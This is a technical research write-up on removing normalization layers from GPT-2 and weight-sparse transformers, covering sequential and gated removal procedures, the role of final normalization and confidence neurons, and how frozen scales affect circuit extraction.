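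Dominant channels, which weight sparsity seems to encourage, also make it hard to choose a single $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, a channel value of 0.5 becomes 0.46, but values of 10 and 40 both become about 1. With $\alpha = 0.02$, 10 and 40 become 0.20 and 0.66, but 0.5 shrinks to 0.01. The gain can scale small channels back up, but it cannot recover a difference lost to saturation. Giving each channel its own $\alpha$ would address this without linking channels, but would add one parameter per channel.

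A first experiment could compare RMSNorm with DyT, Derf without its shift, and σReparam with no normalization layers, in sparse and dense models with eight blocks and 2,048 channels. A natural starting point for $\alpha$ in DyT is 1.0 before attention and 0.5 elsewhere, the values Zhu and colleagues found for dense models of the same width and depth.

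## Removing normalization after training

Researchers can also train a model with normalization and remove it afterwards. The normalization layers stabilize training, and a fixed scale that folds into the neighboring weights then replaces them. In dense GPT-2 models, the best runs of each published procedure end with a loss on OpenWebText at most 0.07 higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. These procedures are plausible for weight-sparse transformers too, but nobody seems to have tried them there.

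### One layer at a time

The most direct approach is to replace every layer's scale with its average at once and then fine-tune. When Heimersheim tried this on GPT-2 Small, the loss became undefined or stayed far above 20, compared with 10.8 for guessing at random among the model's roughly 50,000 tokens. Freezing the layers a few at a time still made the loss jump, sometimes to about 20, but further training brought it back down.

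Baroni and colleagues developed this into a procedure that works up to GPT-2 XL. Their fixed-scale version of LayerNorm keeps everything except the per-token standard deviation:

$$\mathrm{FakeLN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma} + \beta$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is the average standard deviation over all tokens in a batch. Each training step uses about half a million tokens.

1. Fine-tune the model with all its normalization layers for 20 to 50 steps.
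2. In the first block, replace the normalization before the MLP layer with the fixed-scale version. Use the current average for $\bar\sigma$ and never update it again.
3. Train for two to four steps, do the same in the next block, and continue to the last one.
4. Go through the blocks again for the inputs to the queries and keys, and a third time, with slightly longer gaps, for the inputs to the values.
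5. Replace the final normalization, then keep training until the loss settles.

A GPT-2 block has one normalization layer for queries, keys and values together. The procedure treats it as two copies so that normalization can be removed from the value path later, because Heimersheim found that path more sensitive and got more stable runs this way. The table gives the training steps at which removals happen in the smallest and largest models.

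| Model | MLP | Query/key | Value | Final | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 12 blocks | 20–42 | 44–66 | 68–101 | 104 | 300 |
| XL, 48 blocks | 50–238 | 242–430 | 434–716 | 722 | 800 |

The whole run takes about 157 million tokens for Small and 413 million for XL, so a model with 12 times as many parameters needs only 2.6 times as much text.

Using the current average matters because the scales drift during fine-tuning. Heimersheim had computed the averages from 16 prompts. Baroni and colleagues recompute them on every batch until removal, and smooth them with a running average for the two larger models.

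### Evening out the scales

A single constant works for tokens with similar scales, but some tokens in GPT-2 have very different scales. The residual vector of the first token in a text typically grows to nearly ten times the length of the others. If the constant fits the later tokens, the first token's input to the next layer is nearly ten times too large. Heimersheim used a separate constant for the first token and end-of-text tokens, then removed this exception near the end of fine-tuning.

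Baroni and colleagues instead add a term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\sigma_{b,s} - \hat\sigma)^2\big]$$

Here $\sigma_{b,s}$ is the standard deviation of token $s$ in sequence $b$, measured just before the final normalization, and $\hat\sigma$ is its average over ordinary tokens, which exclude first tokens and end-of-text tokens. The penalty applies to every token, so training pulls the outliers' standard deviations toward that average. Suppose that ordinary tokens have a standard deviation of 10 and the first of 1,024 tokens has one of 100. With $\lambda = 0.1$, that one token adds about 0.8 to the average loss, which strongly pushes its standard deviation down.

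The scales even out. In GPT-2 Medium without normalization, the length of the first token's vector stays between about 300 and 500 in every layer, while with LayerNorm it grows to about 3,600. The same change occurred in runs without the extra loss term, so fixing the scales is enough to cause it. The extra term mainly makes the process more stable. An early version of the procedure that lacked the term worked for GPT-2 Small but failed on larger models.

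### Spikes and exploding gradients

The biggest jumps in the loss come during the MLP removals, perhaps partly because these happen first, before the model has adjusted to any fixed scale. Removing normalization from the query/key and value paths causes only small jumps, but gradients explode most often during the value removals, sometimes over several steps and sometimes within one. In some runs, Baroni and colleagues could remove the MLP or query/key normalizations from all blocks at once, but the value removals always needed gaps between them.

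How errors spread could explain this, though nobody has tested the explanation. If a query or key is too large, attention becomes sharper, but the attention weights still lie between 0 and 1. If the MLP input of one token is too large, the error starts at that token only. But an oversized value vector enters the residual stream of every later token that attends to it. The first token is the most likely source of oversized value vectors, and about 55% of the attention heads in the original model give it at least 30% of their attention.

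Slower removal helps only up to a point. Heimersheim tried five schedules on GPT-2 Small. One froze every internal normalization layer at step 50 and removed the final normalization and the exceptions for outlier tokens later. Its loss was 3.130, compared with 2.989 for a model fine-tuned with LayerNorm. The best schedule spread the removals over about 1,000 steps and reached 3.000, compared with 2.966 for its control. Another gave every removal its own step and avoided the large spikes in loss, but its final loss was slightly higher, at 3.006, so a smoother loss curve doesn't guarantee a better final model.

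A schedule for removing normalization that works at one model size may not work at another. The Large and XL models needed a lot of hyperparameter tuning, although the general strategy carried over.

### The cost in loss

Models without normalization should be compared with a control that had the same fine-tuning but kept its normalization, because fine-tuning on OpenWebText lowers the loss by itself. On OpenWebText, the original GPT-2 Small has a loss of 3.101, the version without normalization 3.080, and the control 3.013. Removal therefore raises the loss by 0.067 relative to the control. For GPT-2 XL, the loss is 2.505 without normalization and 2.480 for the control, a difference of 0.025. The controls were trained without the auxiliary loss, so these differences include any effect of that term.

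Baroni and colleagues expected longer fine-tuning to close the gap, but the gap stayed about the same. Heimersheim estimates that a gap of 0.05 is equivalent to the difference between a model of 117 million parameters and one of 93 million trained with the same compute. That would matter in a commercial product but may be acceptable to someone who wants a small model to study.

On the Pile, a large collection of mixed text, GPT-2 XL without normalization has a mean loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original. The medians are close, at 1.09 and 1.01. Baroni and colleagues traced the difference in means to 3 of the 10,000 test sequences. To raise the mean that much, these three sequences must have an average loss above 400,000 per token, and the loss on single tokens reached 5 million. In each sequence, the high losses begin at a form feed, a tab or a second line break directly after a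 line break. These combinations were missing from the fine-tuning data. Losses this large require enormous logits, which an active final normalization layer would prevent.

When Baroni and colleagues excluded sequences containing tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, the XL model scored 2.399 and its control 2.382. So the model does well on familiar text but can fail very badly on rare input. They first concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The conference version, *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, claims only that LayerNorm is not essential for comparable performance in these models. The experiments support this narrower claim better.

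### Fading the layers out together

Heimersheim had suggested blending gradually from the live scale to the constant, but explored the idea only briefly. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall built their method on it in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*. Each RMSNorm layer becomes a mixture of itself and a fixed-scale version:

$$y = g\,\frac{\gamma \odot x}{r} + (1-g)\,c\,\tilde\gamma \odot x$$

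The gate $g$ is one number that all the fading layers share. While it is 1, the model is an ordinary pre-norm transformer. When fading begins, $\tilde\gamma$ starts as a copy of the gain $\gamma$, each layer gets its own constant $c$, and both gains continue to train. The gate then follows half a cosine wave,

$$g = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \cos \pi t\big)$$

with $t$ running from 0 to 1 over the fading period. It falls slowly at first, fastest in the middle, and slowly again at the end. For the vector (2, 4, 4, 8), whose scale is 5, and a constant $c$ of 1/4, the multiplier on every channel goes from 0.2 through 0.225 at the halfway point to 0.25, if the gains stay at 1. The cross-channel term in the derivative carries a factor of $g$, so the links between channels fade in proportion to the gate and vanish when it reaches zero.

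The constant is the one that brings the two halves of the mixture closest together when fading begins. Minimizing the mean squared difference between them gives

$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\gamma \odot x\rVert^2 / r\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\gamma \odot x\rVert^2\big]}$$

which running averages can estimate while normalization is still live. If all the gains are 1, this simplifies to $\mathbb{E}[r]/\mathbb{E}[r^2]$, because $\lVert x\rVert^2$ is $d\,r^2$. The equivalent for sequential removal is $1/\mathbb{E}[r]$.

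The two constants nearly agree when tokens have similar scales. If half the tokens have a scale of 4 and half a scale of 6, sequential removal divides by 5 and the least-squares constant is equivalent to dividing by 5.2. But outliers affect the least-squares constant more, because its calculation squares the scales. If the first token's scale is 10 and every other token's is 1, the divisors are 1.01 and 1.09 in texts of 1,024 tokens, and 1.04 and 1.34 in texts of 256 tokens, the context length Gao and colleagues mostly use. At 256 tokens, the least-squares constant would make the fixed half of the mixture start out about a quarter too small for ordinary tokens. The trainable gain can correct this as the gate falls, but leaving first tokens out of the averages would avoid the problem.

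### Results with the final layer kept

Kanavalau and colleagues tested the method in two settings. In the first, they trained small eight-block models from random weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and faded out the internal normalization layers during training rather than after it. The gate stays at 1 for the first 5% of training and falls over the rest, while an auxiliary loss holds the scale before the final normalization near a fixed target. The losses are averages over six random seeds.

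| Parameters | RMSNorm throughout | Internal layers faded out | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 2.154 | 2.185 | 1.5% |
| 3M | 1.756 | 1.783 | 1.5% |
| 9M | 1.462 | 1.484 | 1.5% |
| 30M | 1.277 | 1.286 | 0.7% |

Training losses with and without fading stay close until the gate reaches zero near the end of training. The smaller loss increase at 30 million parameters is encouraging, but that model also trained for twice as many steps as the two smallest, so size may not be the reason.

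The second setting was fine-tuning GPT-2 on OpenWebText, with Baroni and colleagues' hyperparameters and a fading period that roughly matched the sequential schedule.

| GPT-2 model | Fine-tuned control | Sequential, all layers | Gated, final layer kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.058 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.755 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.628 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.514 |

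Gated removal does better than sequential removal at three model sizes and worse at the largest, but this comparison favors it because it leaves one normalization layer in place. When that layer is removed too, gated removal does better only for Small and Large. The results have no error bars, and the differences are too small to show which method is better. The gate's practical advantage is that a single curve replaces a list of separate removals (145 for GPT-2 XL).

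The gated XL model's loss does not blow up on the Pile, where it averages 2.530. The gated Large model does slightly better than its control on the filtered Pile (2.491 vs. 2.507) but clearly worse on the unfiltered Pile (2.786 vs. 2.623). The extra loss must come mostly from sequences with unfamiliar tokens, so keeping the final normalization does not seem to fully protect a model against them.

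Folding the fixed scales into the weights also made text generation 15% to 18% faster in the 30-million-parameter model. This might help researchers who run a model many times, although the speedup depends on hardware and software.

### Twenty-five layers in a sparsemax model

Somani applied sequential removal to a model the size of GPT-2 Small with two architectural changes: sparsemax attention, which can give tokens a weight of exactly zero, and LeakyReLU neurons, whose activation function is made of two straight pieces. The model has 25 LayerNorms, two in each of its 12 blocks and one at the end. Fine-tuning took 5,000 steps and 1.3 billion tokens, more than three times the number of tokens used for GPT-2 XL. The last scale became fixed at step 3,400.

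The loss on OpenWebText rose by 0.0087, from 3.1969 to 3.2056. This increase is measured against the model before fine-tuning, so it is not directly comparable to the 0.067 for GPT-2 Small. Somani reports no control trained for another 5,000 steps with LayerNorm. Such a control would probably have improved, so 0.0087 is better read as a lower bound on how much removing LayerNorm raises the loss. On a second dataset, WikiText-103, perplexity fell from 57.2 to 52.5, which may partly reflect the additional training.

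The fixed standard deviations ranged from about 0.031 in early layers to 0.303 near the output, so each layer needs its own constant. Folding at first appeared to change the model's outputs, but Somani traced the discrepancy to rounding in a 16-bit number format. When Somani folded in 64-bit precision and compared the outputs in 32-bit, every logit matched to within 0.0001.

This model has sparse attention but dense weights. It shows that removal can work with an unusual architecture, which is somewhat encouraging for weight-sparse models. However, its neurons had hundreds of connections that could adapt to the change.

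### An untested protocol for sparse weights

No published run seems to combine normalization removal with weight sparsity. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim work with weight-sparse models, but they interpret individual weights in existing ones. Somani mentions weight-sparse pretraining only as a future step. A first attempt on a finished model with RMSNorm could go as follows:

1. Run the model on ordinary Python code and record the scale $r$ for every token at every normalization layer. A token whose scale is twice the planned constant will get inputs twice as large as before, so the spread of $r$ shows which layers will be hard to remove.
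2. Add a gate to each internal layer and leave the final normalization live.
3. Lower the gate over a few hundred million tokens, with an auxiliary loss that evens out $r$ across tokens.
4. Train a control on the same tokens, with live normalization and the same rule for the masks.
5. Fold the constants into the weights in high precision, then check that the logits match and that L0 has not changed.

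If this fails, sequential removal is the natural alternative. Adapting it to RMSNorm only requires replacing the standard deviation with the root mean square and omitting the mean subtraction.

A fixed-scale RMSNorm only multiplies each channel by a constant, so folding it into the weights leaves zero weights at zero. The fixed-scale versions of LayerNorm in both procedures also subtract the mean, and folding that subtraction into the weights would make zero weights nonzero. LayerNorm in a sparse model should therefore be replaced with RMSNorm before removal begins.

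The constant does not change which channels make up the largest quarter, because multiplying all channels by the same positive number preserves their ranking. The gain can change the ranking, so unless the model was trained without one, it has to remain as a separate step that multiplies each channel independently. In the gated formula, the two gains could also diverge and rank channels differently, which is a reason to use one shared gain in a sparse model.

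Normalization gains should be folded into the weights only after training is over. Magnitude masking compares the weights within a matrix, and folding in a gain makes some rows larger relative to others, so folding during training would change which weights the next masking step keeps.

### Fixed or moving masks

The simplest rule for the masks is to record which weights are zero at the start and reset them to zero after every update. The model then keeps the same possible edges, which makes its circuits easy to compare before and after removal. The drawback is that few weights can change to help the model adapt. A model with eight blocks and 2,048 channels has about 400 million weights outside its embeddings, of which only about 400,000 are nonzero in the sparsest case.

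The alternative is to choose the largest weights again after each step, as Gao and colleagues do in training. L0 still stays constant, but connections can move to where they are more useful. The two rules would probably behave alike, though, unless the learning rate were much higher than is typical of fine-tuning. Suppose that the smallest surviving weight in a matrix is 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.0006, the value for GPT-2 Small. Adam typically changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate in one step, so a zero weight reaches about 0.0006 and masking sets it back to zero. It can replace only a weight that has shrunk almost to zero.

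Removing normalization during the original training would let the masks adjust more, but copying the TinyStories schedule would be a mistake. That schedule sets $c$ after 5% of training, when about 90% of the weights are still nonzero. The scales may change several-fold as masking continues, and only the trainable gain could adjust to this. The gate would be down to 0.54 when L0 reached its target, halfway through training. The factor of $1/\sqrt{L_0}$ in the learning rate reaches its maximum at the same point, so normalization would be about half removed when training is probably least stable.

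It seems safer to hold the gate at 1 until L0 has reached its target, measure $c$ then, and fade the layers out over the rest of training. The largest and sparsest models take 80% of training to reach their target, which leaves 20% for the fade. The comparison also requires a second full training run with normalization. Starting from one of the released models takes less compute, so it is the better first experiment.

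### Where removal would probably go wrong

The most likely failure is that the loss jumps and never recovers. Training can spread small corrections across thousands of connections in GPT-2, but a sparse neuron may have only four incoming weights and a bias. If $r$ is 20% above the constant on some tokens, the neuron's input is 20% too large on those tokens, and changing its weights to correct this also affects every other token. Circuits that compare a size with a threshold, such as the one that counts brackets, are most at risk. A longer fading period would give the rest of the model more time to even out the scales.

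The scales could vary a lot initially if the dominant channels are large on some tokens and small on others. Some of the models that Gao and colleagues trained have an attention sink in each head, a learned constant that lets the head attend to nothing in particular. Heads in ordinary models often use the first token this way. Models with built-in sinks may therefore have milder first-token outliers, which would make them better candidates for removing normalization, but this needs checking.

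The auxiliary loss has a loophole, because a large constant in one channel can greatly reduce the penalty. Suppose the sum of squares is 100 on some tokens and 400 on others, so that their scales differ by a factor of 2. If one bias adds a constant 40 to an empty channel, the sums become 1,700 and 2,000, and the scales differ by only 8%. If an early layer does this, all later removals become easier, and the change adds only one nonzero parameter and one large channel. If the last block does it, the penalty nearly disappears, but the scales at earlier layers, where removal takes place, remain as uneven as before. Logging $r$ at every layer, not only before the final normalization, would reveal this.

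Removing normalization can make gradients explode. Gao and colleagues clip only by the gradient's root mean square, which may do little to contain this. Kanavalau and colleagues limit the gradient's norm to 1, which is stricter and therefore the better starting point.

A model that works after normalization is removed could still fail on rare input, so tests on Python code should include tabs, form feeds and unusual characters, and should report the median and the worst tokens alongside the mean. Comparisons of circuit size, like those of loss, need a control model that gets the same extra training but keeps normalization. Gao and colleagues found that training on more tokens generally made pruned circuits larger even as it improved prediction, so without a control, an increase caused by extra training could look like an effect of removal.

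If removing every internal normalization layer proves impractical, the gate can apply to any subset of them. The quote-closing circuit reads the residual stream through only two, one before the first MLP layer and one before the attention head in layer 10. Removing only those two would make the circuit's reads independent of the shared scale and leave normalization in place everywhere else.

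## Why the final normalization layer is a special case

The final normalization layer sets the size of the logits, and so how confident the model's predictions are, whereas internal ones set the size of the inputs to attention and MLP layers. Without the final one, training can lower the loss simply by making the last residual vector longer. A penalty on the vector's length can prevent this, but runs that keep the final normalization layer are more reliable. The drawback of keeping it is that it puts a nonlinear step between every circuit and the output.

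### Why a longer vector does not help

Let $h$ be a token's residual vector just before the final normalization, and $L$ the loss on its prediction. With the gain folded away, the logits are $W_U h / r(h)$. In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, Kanavalau and colleagues prove that the gradient of $L$ has no component along $h$:

1. Multiplying $h$ by a positive number $a$ also multiplies $r(h)$ by $a$, so the logits and the loss stay the same.
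2. $L(ah)$ is therefore constant in $a$, and its derivative with respect to $a$ is zero.
3. By the chain rule, that derivative at $a = 1$ is $\nabla_h L \cdot h$, so $\nabla_h L \cdot h = 0$.

A small step against the gradient changes the direction of $h$ but, to first order, not its length. The proof holds for any differentiable loss and also for LayerNorm, if we ignore the tiny constant under the square root.

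The output of an internal normalization layer also doesn't depend on the length of its input, but the residual stream bypasses the layer, so its length can still affect later computation. Nothing bypasses the final normalization layer except the bigram table in Gao and colleagues' models, which does not depend on $h$.

### Logit growth without the final layer

Without final normalization, the logits are $z = W_U h$, up to a constant. If $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ and $y$ is the correct token, the gradient of cross-entropy along $h$ becomes

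$$\nabla_h L \cdot h = \sum_i p_i z_i - z_y$$

This expression is the probability-weighted average logit minus the correct token's logit, $z_y$. Suppose $z_y$ exceeds every other logit by at least $m > 0$. The wrong tokens have a total probability of $1-p_y$, so the average is at least $(1-p_y)\,m$ below $z_y$. The expression is therefore negative, and a gradient step lengthens $h$.

For a two-token example, let $h$ have two channels that serve directly as the two logits, and let the first token be correct.

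| $h$ | Loss without normalization | Loss with RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0.313 | 0.426 |
| (4, 2) | 0.127 | 0.426 |
| (20, 10) | 0.00005 | 0.426 |

At $h = (2, 1)$, the gradient without normalization is (−0.27, 0.27), and its dot product with $h$ is −0.27. With RMSNorm, the gradient is (−0.13, 0.26) and the dot product is zero, so the model can improve only by changing the ratio between the channels.

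Lengthening $h$ increases the loss when the model is wrong. If the second token were correct, lengthening $h$ from (2, 1) to (4, 2) would raise the loss without normalization from 1.31 to 2.13. If the first token is correct in 90% of the contexts that produce this vector, the average loss is lowest when the gap between the logits is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, and further growth increases it. The proposition covers one token at a time, so it does not prove that logits grow forever. However, Kanavalau and colleagues found that logits grew rapidly in their TinyStories runs when they removed the final normalization layer without replacing it, which they call "logit chasing".

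### Growth in the unembedding

Final normalization fixes the size of the vector that the unembedding matrix multiplies, but not the size of the matrix, so the logits can still grow. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) reports on models of 404 million parameters trained on 96 billion tokens with RMSNorm. At a high learning rate, one run appeared stable for most of training, then its loss rose and never recovered. Its logits had been growing because Adam's updates shift the average output embedding, which moves all of a token's logits together.

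Adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities in exact arithmetic, but it makes rounding errors larger. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) gives the example of one logit at 128.5 and ten at 128, where rounding the first to 128 lowers its probability from 0.142 to 0.091. In the experiments on loss spikes, computing the output layer in 32-bit precision kept training stable even though the logits still grew.

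Not all of the remedies suit a sparse model. Stollenwerk and colleagues subtract the average output embedding from every row of the unembedding after each step. Under magnitude masking, this would turn zero weights into nonzero ones, as folding LayerNorm's mean subtraction into the weights does. Two older methods preserve the zeros. The z-loss penalizes the squared logarithm of the softmax denominator, and soft-capping replaces each logit $z$ with $c\tanh(z/c)$, usually with $c = 30$.

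Soft-capping the logits could also prevent extreme losses in a model without final normalization, such as those of the normalization-free GPT-2 XL on rare input. With $c = 30$ and GPT-2's vocabulary, no token's loss could exceed about 71. Soft-capping would apply a nonlinear function to each logit, but it would not add links between channels.

### Holding the scale at a fixed target

Kanavalau and colleagues replace the missing anchor with an extra loss on the scale of $h$:

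$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(h)-s)^2\big]$$

The target $s$ is a running average of the scale, recorded while normalization is fully live and frozen when removal begins. The gradient of this loss for one token is

$$\frac{2\lambda\,(r-s)}{d\,r}\,h$$

The gradient of the length penalty points along $h$, a direction in which final normalization would have allowed no gradient. A step against this gradient moves the length of $h$ toward the target. As the correct token approaches certainty, the cross-entropy gradient fades, while the penalty's gradient grows with distance from the target, so the length can settle.

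The auxiliary loss of Baroni and colleagues looks almost the same, but it recomputes its target on every batch, so it penalizes differences in size between tokens, but not their common size. The table compares the two penalties for four ordinary tokens. It omits $\lambda$ and uses 10 as the fixed target.

| Scales of the four tokens | Recomputed target | Fixed target |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 10, 10, 11 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
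| 18, 20, 20, 22 | 2 | 102 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0 | 100 |

If the target is recomputed, all the vectors can double in length without penalty once their scales are equal. This may not matter much in a fine-tuning run of a few hundred steps, but it makes a recomputed target a poor substitute for final normalization in a long run. With a fixed target, the unembedding can still grow, so the size of the logits needs monitoring either way.

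### Results with every layer removed

With the fixed-target loss, Kanavalau and colleagues could remove the final normalization layer along with the internal ones. On TinyStories, the loss was 0.8% to 1.8% higher than with RMSNorm throughout. Removing only the internal layers accounted for most of that increase. The GPT-2 losses were measured on OpenWebText.

| Model | Final layer kept | All layers removed | Difference |
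|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, 1M | 2.1852 | 2.1930 | +0.0078 |
| TinyStories, 3M | 1.7828 | 1.7874 | +0.0046 |
| TinyStories, 9M | 1.4837 | 1.4837 | 0.0000 |
| TinyStories, 30M | 1.2859 | 1.2868 | +0.0009 |
| GPT-2 Small | 3.0584 | 3.0685 | +0.0101 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.7550 | 2.7715 | +0.0165 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.6277 | 2.6230 | −0.0047 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.5144 | 2.5305 | +0.0161 |

Full removal is riskier than the averages suggest. The 9-million-parameter average excludes one of six runs because its loss was unusually high. At 30 million parameters, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.0041 without the final normalization layer and 0.0010 with it. That spread matters more than the mean to someone who can do only one sparse training run.

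The extra loss strongly suppressed logit growth and brought gradient sizes in the blocks close to those of models that kept the final layer. On the unfiltered Pile, the fully normalization-free GPT-2 XL had a mean loss of 2.65, so it avoided the extreme losses that sequential removal had caused on a few sequences. The fixed target may explain this, but the removal schedules also differed.

Two details of the TinyStories setup could matter for sparse models. Kanavalau and colleagues used the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, and they used no weight decay. Gao and colleagues trained separate matrices, so the unembedding can grow without changing the input embeddings, but their weight decay of 0.1 discourages this growth.

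### Confidence neurons

Some dense models adjust their certainty through the final normalization scale. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies neurons in the last MLP layer that have large output weights but barely affect any logit directly, because they write to directions that the unembedding maps close to zero. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the 768 directions are like this. Writing to them lengthens the residual vector, so the final normalization divides the vector by a larger number and all the logits shrink.

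Suppose the stream is (3, 1, 0, 0) and the unembedding doubles the first two channels to get the logits of two tokens. The final normalization layer divides the stream by a scale of 1.58, so the logits are 3.79 and 1.26, and the first token has a probability of 0.93. If a neuron writes a 5 to the fourth channel, the scale rises to 2.96, the logits fall to 2.03 and 0.68, and the probability drops to 0.79, but the ranking stays the same. With a fixed scale, the neuron would have no effect on the logits, because the unembedding uses only the first two channels.

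To confirm the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues ablated neurons twice, once normally and once with the final normalization layer's scale held at its original value. For 100 random neurons, ablation changed the loss by about the same amount both times. For six confidence neurons, holding the scale fixed removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. They found confidence neurons in models of up to 7 billion parameters, including LLaMA2 7B, which uses RMSNorm.

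One of these neurons in GPT-2 Small is active on repeated text, where the model can assign very high probability to the repetition continuing. Capping the neuron's activation at its average reduced the entropy of the predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, by up to 70%. The neuron slightly increases the loss when the model predicts the right token and prevents large losses when the model assigns high probability to a wrong one.

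Baroni and colleagues found the same neurons in GPT-2 Medium before and after removing normalization. In the original model, ablating the top three neurons lowered entropy by more than 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the model without normalization, the neurons kept their large weights, but ablating them had no effect.

The model also became overconfident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first figure as 0.0019, but gives an interval of 0.018 to 0.020.)

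The disabled neurons do not account for all of this. Entropy drops by about 12%, several times the drop from ablating the top three neurons. When Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three in the fine-tuned GPT-2 Small control, its entropy matched that of the normalization-free model, but a gap of 0.06 in loss remained. Fine-tuning itself also affects entropy. In GPT-2 XL, entropy was 2.396 originally, 2.381 without normalization and 2.358 in the control, so the control was the most confident of the three. Calibration error rose only from 0.022 to 0.025.

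*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that base models and their post-trained versions differ in confidence but have largely the same confidence neurons, with similar weights. This is another reason not to overestimate the importance of these neurons.

Weight sparsity could make such neurons easier to form. With 2,048 channels, a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens and 1 weight in 1,000 nonzero, the unembedding has about two nonzero weights per channel. If these were scattered at random, about 260 channels would connect to no logit. A neuron could then lower the model's confidence through a single edge to one of those channels, and a circuit diagram would show no path from that edge to the logits. Nobody seems to have looked for this in a weight-sparse model, though the test with the scale held fixed would find it.

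### Removing the internal layers and keeping the last

Keeping only the final normalization leaves one division per token. No attention or MLP layer comes after it, so it cannot shift a threshold inside a circuit or change the input one neuron receives from another. An analyst can treat the logits before division, $W_U h$, as a sum of contributions from everything written to the residual stream, and divide by $r$ at the end.

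The final normalization layer's division still affects every circuit's result. In GPT-2 Small, the error in estimates of a head's direct effect that hold the scale constant comes from this layer, so removing the internal normalization layers would not eliminate it. Pruning can also reach a target loss by changing the final scale, as Drori observed in sparse models.

In most models, changing the final scale alters the model's confidence but not which token ranks first. The models of Gao and colleagues are an exception because they add the bigram table after dividing by the scale. Suppose a circuit puts the right token's logit 3 above the wrong token's before the division, and the table then adds 1 more to the wrong token than to the right one. The right token ends up 0.5 ahead if the scale is 2, but 0.25 behind if the scale is 4. Anyone who keeps the final layer in such a model should therefore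 record its scale along with the circuit.

Overconfidence is a weaker reason to keep the layer, at least for circuit work. If all the logits are too large by the same factor, scaling the unembedding by a constant corrects them. Gao and colleagues make a similar correction, refitting a scale and a shift on the final logits because their pruned models are often badly calibrated, though they are unsure whether this is principled. However, a constant cannot replace confidence neurons, which lower the model's confidence on particular tokens.

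For a first attempt on a sparse model, keeping the final normalization layer seems better. This avoids the least reliable part of removal, and the remaining nonlinearity is a single scale factor per token, which is easy to record. Removing this layer too makes sense when an analysis needs exact direct effects on the logits, if a fixed-target loss keeps the scale steady and training is stable across several seeds.

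## Freezing normalization scales while extracting a circuit

Pruning can shrink the residual stream, and live normalization then magnifies whatever remains, which can make a circuit look better than it is. Freezing each scale at its value in the unpruned model prevents this. An appendix to Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* seems to contain the only direct test on weight-sparse models. With frozen scales, circuits were much larger at the same task loss, and they generalized better in one model but worse in another. Freezing is therefore a sensible precaution, but it does not guarantee that a circuit is faithful, meaning it performs the task the same way as the full model.

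### Drori's models and tasks

Drori trained four two-layer models on 2 billion tokens of SimpleStories, a collection of simple stories.

| Channels | Weights that are nonzero | Number of nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | All | 1.4M |
| 1,024 | 1 in 64 | 0.5M |
| 3,072 | 1 in 200 | 1.3M |
| 4,096 | 1 in 500 | 0.9M |

One task is to continue a sentence such as "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". Another is a simplified form of a standard test called indirect object identification (IOI). Its prompts contain two names, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the right answer is "him". The last task is to end a sentence with a question mark or a period.

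Drori prunes by learning an on-off switch for every node, as Gao and colleagues do, but sets deleted nodes to zero instead of their average value and measures circuit size in nodes instead of edges.

### How shrinking the stream strengthens a weak signal

Drori found that the residual stream entering the final normalization layer has a smaller root mean square in the pruned model than in the original. This suggests how a very small circuit could reach a low loss. Suppose many nodes in the full model each contribute a little toward the right answer. The circuit keeps only a few of these nodes, but it also removes most of the rest of the stream, so the final normalization divides by a much smaller number and amplifies the contributions that remain.

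In an example with four channels, suppose the first channel holds the evidence for the right answer, and its normalized value is the gap between the logits of the right and wrong tokens. In the full model, ten nodes each write 0.4 to this channel, for a total of 4. Pruning keeps one of the ten. The second channel still holds 0.3 from the token's embedding, which pruning cannot delete because embeddings are not nodes.

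| Model | Final vector | Divisor | Logit gap | Task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | (4, 4, 4, 4) | 4 | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| Pruned, live scale | (0.4, 0.3, 0, 0) | 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.18 |
| Pruned, frozen scale | (0.4, 0.3, 0, 0) | 4 | 0.1 | 0.64 |

A circuit with a tenth of the evidence does better than the full model when normalization is live, but little better than guessing when the scale is frozen. Guessing would give a loss of 0.69.

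The same thing can happen in a model of any width. Let $h$ be the vector before the final normalization, and let $\Delta$ be the unembedding weights of the right token minus those of the wrong one. If $\phi$ is the angle between $h$ and $\Delta$, then

$$\text{gap}_{\text{live}} = \frac{\Delta \cdot h}{r(h)} = \sqrt{d}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\cos\phi, \qquad \text{gap}_{\text{frozen}} = \frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\phi}{r_{\text{full}}}$$

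The length of $h$ cancels in the live formula, so pruning can widen the gap just by removing parts of $h$ that point away from $\Delta$. The length does not cancel in the frozen formula, so the circuit has to produce an $h$ that is long enough as well as pointed in the right direction.

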